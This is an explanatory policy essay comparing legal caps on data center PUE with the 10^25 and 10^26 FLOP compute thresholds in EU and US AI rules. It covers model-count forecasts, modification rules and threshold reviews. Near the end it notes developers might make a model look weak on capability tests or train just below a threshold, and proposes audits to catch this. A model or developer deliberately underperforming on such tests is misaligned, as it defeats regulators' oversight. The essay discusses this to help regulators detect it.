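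Climate explains differences between regions better than it explains the plateau. *Mapping PUE trends by data center region, age and size* (Dietrich and Donnellan, 2025) reports that 27% of sites in Latin America and in the Middle East and Africa had a PUE below 1.5, compared with 50–55% in Europe and North America. Yet some sites in hot regions achieved a PUE below 1.3, so good design can overcome much of the disadvantage. Climate may matter more in future, because Donnellan and colleagues expect a lot of building in subtropical and desert regions.

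Changes in the sample probably explain some of the smaller movements. In 2019 the average rose from 1.58 to 1.67, and Uptime Institute's *Is PUE really going up?* (2019) noted that this was the first time the institute had recorded no improvement. Utility Dive reported one explanation, that companies were moving work to large cloud sites and leaving their own data centers half empty, which would raise PUE at the old sites because much of their overhead is fixed. But the average was back to 1.59 a year later, and companies are unlikely to have moved the work back. A different mix of respondents better explains at least part of the jump.

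The average also depends on which sites are counted. In 2026 it was 1.52 for respondents' own data centers and 1.45 for the largest data center their company runs. To check whether a limit is working, a regulator should therefore follow the same sites from year to year and publish an energy-weighted average as well as a per-site average.

### Legal caps on PUE

Governments began to set limits after most of the easy savings had gone. These are the main ones in three countries:

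| Country | Maximum PUE | Which sites |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1.2 | Sites opening from July 1, 2026 |
| Germany | 1.5 from July 1, 2027, and 1.3 from July 1, 2030 | Older sites |
| China | 1.25, or 1.2 in national computing hubs | New and expanded large sites, under a 2024 plan with targets for the end of 2025 |
| Singapore | 1.3 | New sites in a 2022 pilot; a goal for all sites over ten years from 2024 |

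PUE limits with similar numbers can impose quite different requirements. Germany's cap for older sites applies to the annual average, while Singapore's ten-year goal applies to PUE at full IT load. The site described earlier has a PUE of 1.30 when full and 1.70 when customers have installed only a fifth of the planned servers. In its first years, it could meet Singapore's goal while exceeding even Germany's limit of 1.5.

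Davis thought even builders of new sites might find 1.2 challenging if they also needed a lot of backup equipment. In June 2026, a week before that limit took effect, the German cabinet approved a bill to loosen the rules. Tageblatt's *Regierung lockert Effizienzregeln für Rechenzentren* (2026) reports that the bill would give data centers more time to meet the efficiency requirements and switch to renewable energy. The government promised relief for operators, and the opposition called the bill a step backwards.

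After parliament first debated the bill in September, the German digital industry association Bitkom (2026) asked for further changes, including rules in line with the rest of Europe. *Anhörung zum Energieeffizienzgesetz* (Oder, 2026) reports that environmental groups and the industry disagreed sharply before a committee hearing in October. In a critical guest article, *Wie die Bundesregierung die Regulierung von Rechenzentren aushöhlt*, Burtscher (2026) expected parliament to pass the weaker law in November.

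Germany published its first register of data centers in August 2026. Burtscher reports that 319 sites disclosed their data by name and another 166 did so anonymously, out of an estimated 2,000 that had to report. The true response rate is probably higher than the roughly 24% these figures imply, because the estimate of 2,000 covers sites above 100 kW, while the 2023 law applies from 300 kW.

According to the federal environment agency, a little over a third of the German data centers already met the future PUE requirements. About a third of the sites listed individually were above 1.5. Burtscher concludes that strict limits are feasible and that many sites need them. The first conclusion is sound, since a third of operators can comply without moving hundreds of megawatts of servers. The proportions are less reliable, because operators with poor figures had the most reason to stay out of the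 register. Burtscher also says the published data needs to improve and someone should check it.

There is no clear evidence yet that operators are evading the German caps, and the limit for older sites doesn't apply until 2027. But running idle servers would be an obvious way to do it. The earlier site with 300 kW of fixed overhead has a PUE of 1.53 when its servers draw 900 kW, which is over the 2027 limit of 1.50. If the operator added idle servers drawing another 100 kW, the site's total draw would rise by 120 kW, but its PUE would fall to 1.50 and it would comply.

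China has the best survey results. Dietrich and Donnellan found that 78% of its sites had a PUE below 1.5, which might reflect its limits or its newer, larger buildings. The sample also looks small, because the results for Chinese sites 11 to 20 years old (57% below 1.3 and 71% below 1.5) match four and five sites out of seven. Operators also volunteered these figures, which makes them weak evidence that the limits worked.

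The EU may be next, as the Commission is preparing minimum performance standards to go with its A to G labels. Its public consultation is open until December 14, 2026. According to ManagEnergy, the Commission plans to propose a law in the second quarter of 2027, supported by a 24-month study that began in early 2026. On that timetable, the proposal would come out months before the study ends.

Dietrich and Donnellan expect a PUE limit of 1.5, which about half of the sites in their global survey would fail. They warn that many would have to upgrade or close. Less than half of computing would be at risk, because the failing sites tend to be small. It might be better to require old buildings to improve on their own past PUE by a given amount, since the metric was designed for that comparison.

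### How legislators chose 10^25 and 10^26

A data center operator must stay under a PUE cap, but a developer that exceeds a compute threshold can keep training and takes on extra duties. Legislators therefore had to decide which models warranted those duties.

Both main thresholds date from late 2023, when GPT-4 was the best-known large model. Outsiders estimated that OpenAI had used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train it. The US executive order's threshold of 10^26 was about five times higher, so it would first apply to the next generation of models. EU negotiators wanted to cover the most advanced existing models, and the Commission said at the time that their threshold of 10^25 covered GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. California and New York later adopted the US threshold.

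The two figures are round numbers on either side of the largest models of 2023, and neither marks a level at which models become dangerous. They differ by a factor of ten mainly because one government wanted to include those models and the other wanted to start above them.

The EU's lower threshold, for deciding whether a model is general-purpose, began at 10^22 FLOP in the draft guidelines of April 2025 and rose to 10^23 in the final version that July. For the one-billion-parameter model that the Commission had in mind, the formula 6PD shows how much data each figure implies:

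10^22 ÷ (6 × 10^9) ≈ 1.7 trillion tokens

10^23 ÷ (6 × 10^9) ≈ 17 trillion tokens

By 2025, developers were training even very small models on many trillions of tokens, because a small model with more training is cheaper to run than a large one. The draft figure would have covered many models below a billion parameters. The final figure fits current practice better, but it will also become outdated if developers keep adding data.

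### How many models the thresholds will cover

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that 103–306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45–148 will exceed 10^26 (both 90% ranges). They also expect each year to add more models above these thresholds than the year before.

They first projected how much compute the world would use for training each year, then divided it among models of different sizes based on the pattern in earlier years. Suppose developers use 10^27 FLOP for training in one year, and the largest model takes 3 × 10^26 of it. If a tenth of the total usually goes to models between a hundredth and a tenth of the largest one's size, that group gets 10^26 FLOP. If those models average 10^25 FLOP each, there would be ten of them.

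The forecast number of models above each threshold depends heavily on how the leading companies divide their compute. If they put more of it into a few very large training runs, fewer models will cross the lower threshold. If they use more of it for experiments or for serving customers, fewer models will cross either threshold.

No complete count exists to compare with the forecast, because most developers keep training compute secret. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 by June 2025. Developers would have to add roughly 20 to 80 models a year from then to reach the forecast range. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that observers expected tens of models to pass the EU line within months, which is broadly consistent with the forecast.

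Epoch AI has made similar projections. It warns that as a fixed threshold falls behind the frontier, these projections probably leave out many smaller models, which developers document less often. It concludes that regulators will have to either deal with many models or raise the threshold over time.

### Models that the American threshold misses

Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026 points in the opposite direction, since most of that year's Claude models, including some at the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. The disclosure covers only released models. According to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic also published data points for three internal models from August, September and November, the last of which scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model.

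Willison (2025) quotes a note by the business professor Ethan Mollick, which says Anthropic told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that future models would be much bigger. At the earlier estimate of $112 million for 10^26 operations, $30 million would pay for about 2.7 × 10^25. That would put the model well above the EU threshold and well below the American one.

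The EU threshold therefore covers more and more models while the American one misses some of the best. Both problems come from using a fixed number while spending and efficiency change. Patel and Han's small experiments imply a 44-fold gain in efficiency from 2019 to 2025, or about 1.9 times a year. At that rate, a result that took 10^26 operations in late 2023 would take about 10^25 by the middle of 2027, although the rate at the frontier could be quite different.

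Anthropic wants to lower the American threshold. According to IT之家, its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and has recommended 10^25 for large AI developers since June 2026. McCandlish also said that relying on 10^26 alone had left the Hugging Face break-in outside the rules. Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than its rivals, so it expects the lower threshold to newly cover more of its own models than of most other developers'.

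If American states lowered the compute threshold, they would cover too many models, as the EU does. But Anthropic's proposal covers only large developers, which would spare universities and small companies the extra work. California already uses a $500 million revenue test for some duties, so legislators could combine it with a lower compute threshold. However, a small company with a very capable model would still be exempt.

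### When someone else modifies a model

Many companies start from another developer's model and train it further. Under the Commission's guidelines, such a company becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model if its own training uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the original had systemic risk, the company takes on the duties for systemic risk too.

The company may not know how much compute the original took. If it also can't estimate the figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead:

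| Original model's compute | A third of it | Limit if the company doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| 9 × 10^24, no systemic risk | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| 6 × 10^25, systemic risk | 2 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |

In the first case, the fallback is 90 times stricter than the ordinary rule. This gives the company a reason to look for the real figure, as ISO's default for purchased cooling does for data center operators. But the original developer has no such reason to provide it, and might prefer to keep it from other companies. A reporting standard could require developers to give companies that build on their models at least a range for the figure.

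The one-third rule is probably too generous for reasoning training. The reinforcement learning that made DeepSeek's R1-Zero much better at mathematics took only about a fifth of its base model's compute. A company that did the same to someone else's model would stay below a third and take on no duties as a provider, even though it had greatly changed the model's abilities.

Several modifications can also add up. Suppose a developer releases an open model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and three companies in turn each add 2.9 × 10^24. Training the final model took 1.77 × 10^25 FLOP in total, well over the EU threshold, but each company added less than a third of the original model's compute. A rule could fix this by having each company count the earlier modifications it knows about along with its own.

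### Who can change the thresholds

The AI Act lets the Commission amend the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law, when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make it out of date. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators. Parliament and the Council have three months to object and can extend that by another three. This is much faster than passing a new law, but someone has to start the process.

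LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note from early 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. The note gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk, which is awkward because those criteria would let the Commission rely less on compute. In April, Bertuzzi reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold but that it had not committed to doing so. The threshold was still 10^25 in December.

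California's SB 53 requires the state's technology department to recommend each year, from January 1, 2027, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The legislature still has to act on the department's recommendations. The first review will come at a useful time, a few weeks after Anthropic's disclosure.

Reviewing a compute threshold is harder than reviewing a PUE cap. Engineers get better at cooling, so a PUE cap only has to become stricter over time, and Germany could write the steps from 1.5 to 1.3 into law years ahead. A compute threshold may need to rise as budgets grow or fall as training methods improve, so a schedule written in 2023 could easily have moved it the wrong way.

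### Fixed lines, moving lines and tests

Regulators could instead set a threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning considered a rule that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute. Their median forecast is that the rule would cover 14–16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, so a regulator could plan its staffing around that number.

However, the number of dangerous models may not stay so steady. If one company trained a model with 2 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would jump to 2 × 10^26 and exempt all the models below it, although none of them had become safer. The rule also assumes that the largest models are the most capable, which Anthropic's figures make doubtful. Since companies keep their compute totals secret, developers couldn't calculate the threshold themselves. The regulator would have to calculate it from confidential reports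 and publish it once a year, perhaps rounded to avoid revealing the size of the largest run.

Capability tests can supplement any of these lines. Heim and Koessler recommend that regulators update compute thresholds and add other measures as the technology changes. McCandlish wants rules to consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of a single training run. The table shows which of four imaginary models each approach would cover, assuming that the largest run so far used 5 × 10^26 FLOP:

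| Model | Fixed at 10^25 | Fixed at 10^26 | A tenth of the largest run | 10^25, or a strong test result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^25, strong in tests | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 2 × 10^25, weak in tests | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 1.2 × 10^26, weak in tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 8 × 10^24, strong in tests | No | No | No | Yes |

Only the last approach covers both strong models. It also covers two weak ones, but a regulator could excuse those from most duties once it had seen their results. Nobody will know that the model in the bottom row is strong unless someone has to test it, so developers would need to run a short, standard set of tests on models well below the main threshold, for example from 10^24 FLOP. Developers might try to make a model look weak, so the regulator should be able to repeat the tests.

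These results would better inform the yearly review. If several models just below the compute threshold performed as well as those above it, the regulator would have a reason to lower the threshold. If the regulator had excused most of the models above the threshold, it could raise the threshold. The regulator should also have a deadline for completing the review and publish its decision, even when it decides to leave the threshold unchanged. Otherwise the threshold can become outdated because nobody reviews it.

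### Whether developers stop just below a threshold

A fixed compute threshold gives developers a reason to finish training slightly below it. Nobody can tell from public information whether they do, because the few published figures are too vague and outside estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of two. Anthropic's disclosure is mild evidence that Anthropic does not. A company trying to avoid the American threshold would probably have used nearly as much compute as it could without crossing it, but many Claude models were far below 10^26, and Anthropic has asked for a lower threshold. The disclosure is little evidence of what other developers do.

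A regulator with the full reports could check for threshold avoidance directly by counting the models between 8 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP and those between 10^25 and 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP. The top of each band is 1.25 times the bottom, so the two should contain similar numbers of models if developers aren't trying to avoid the threshold. In that case, the chance of finding at least 12 of 15 models in the lower band would be about 2%.

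Such a result wouldn't prove that anyone had cheated. Some developers might have planned slightly smaller models, which is legal, while others might have left out synthetic data or assumed a low utilization. The regulator should audit the models in the lower band to find out which they did. Germany could run the same check on its data center register after July 2027 by comparing how many sites report a PUE of 1.49 with how many report 1.51.
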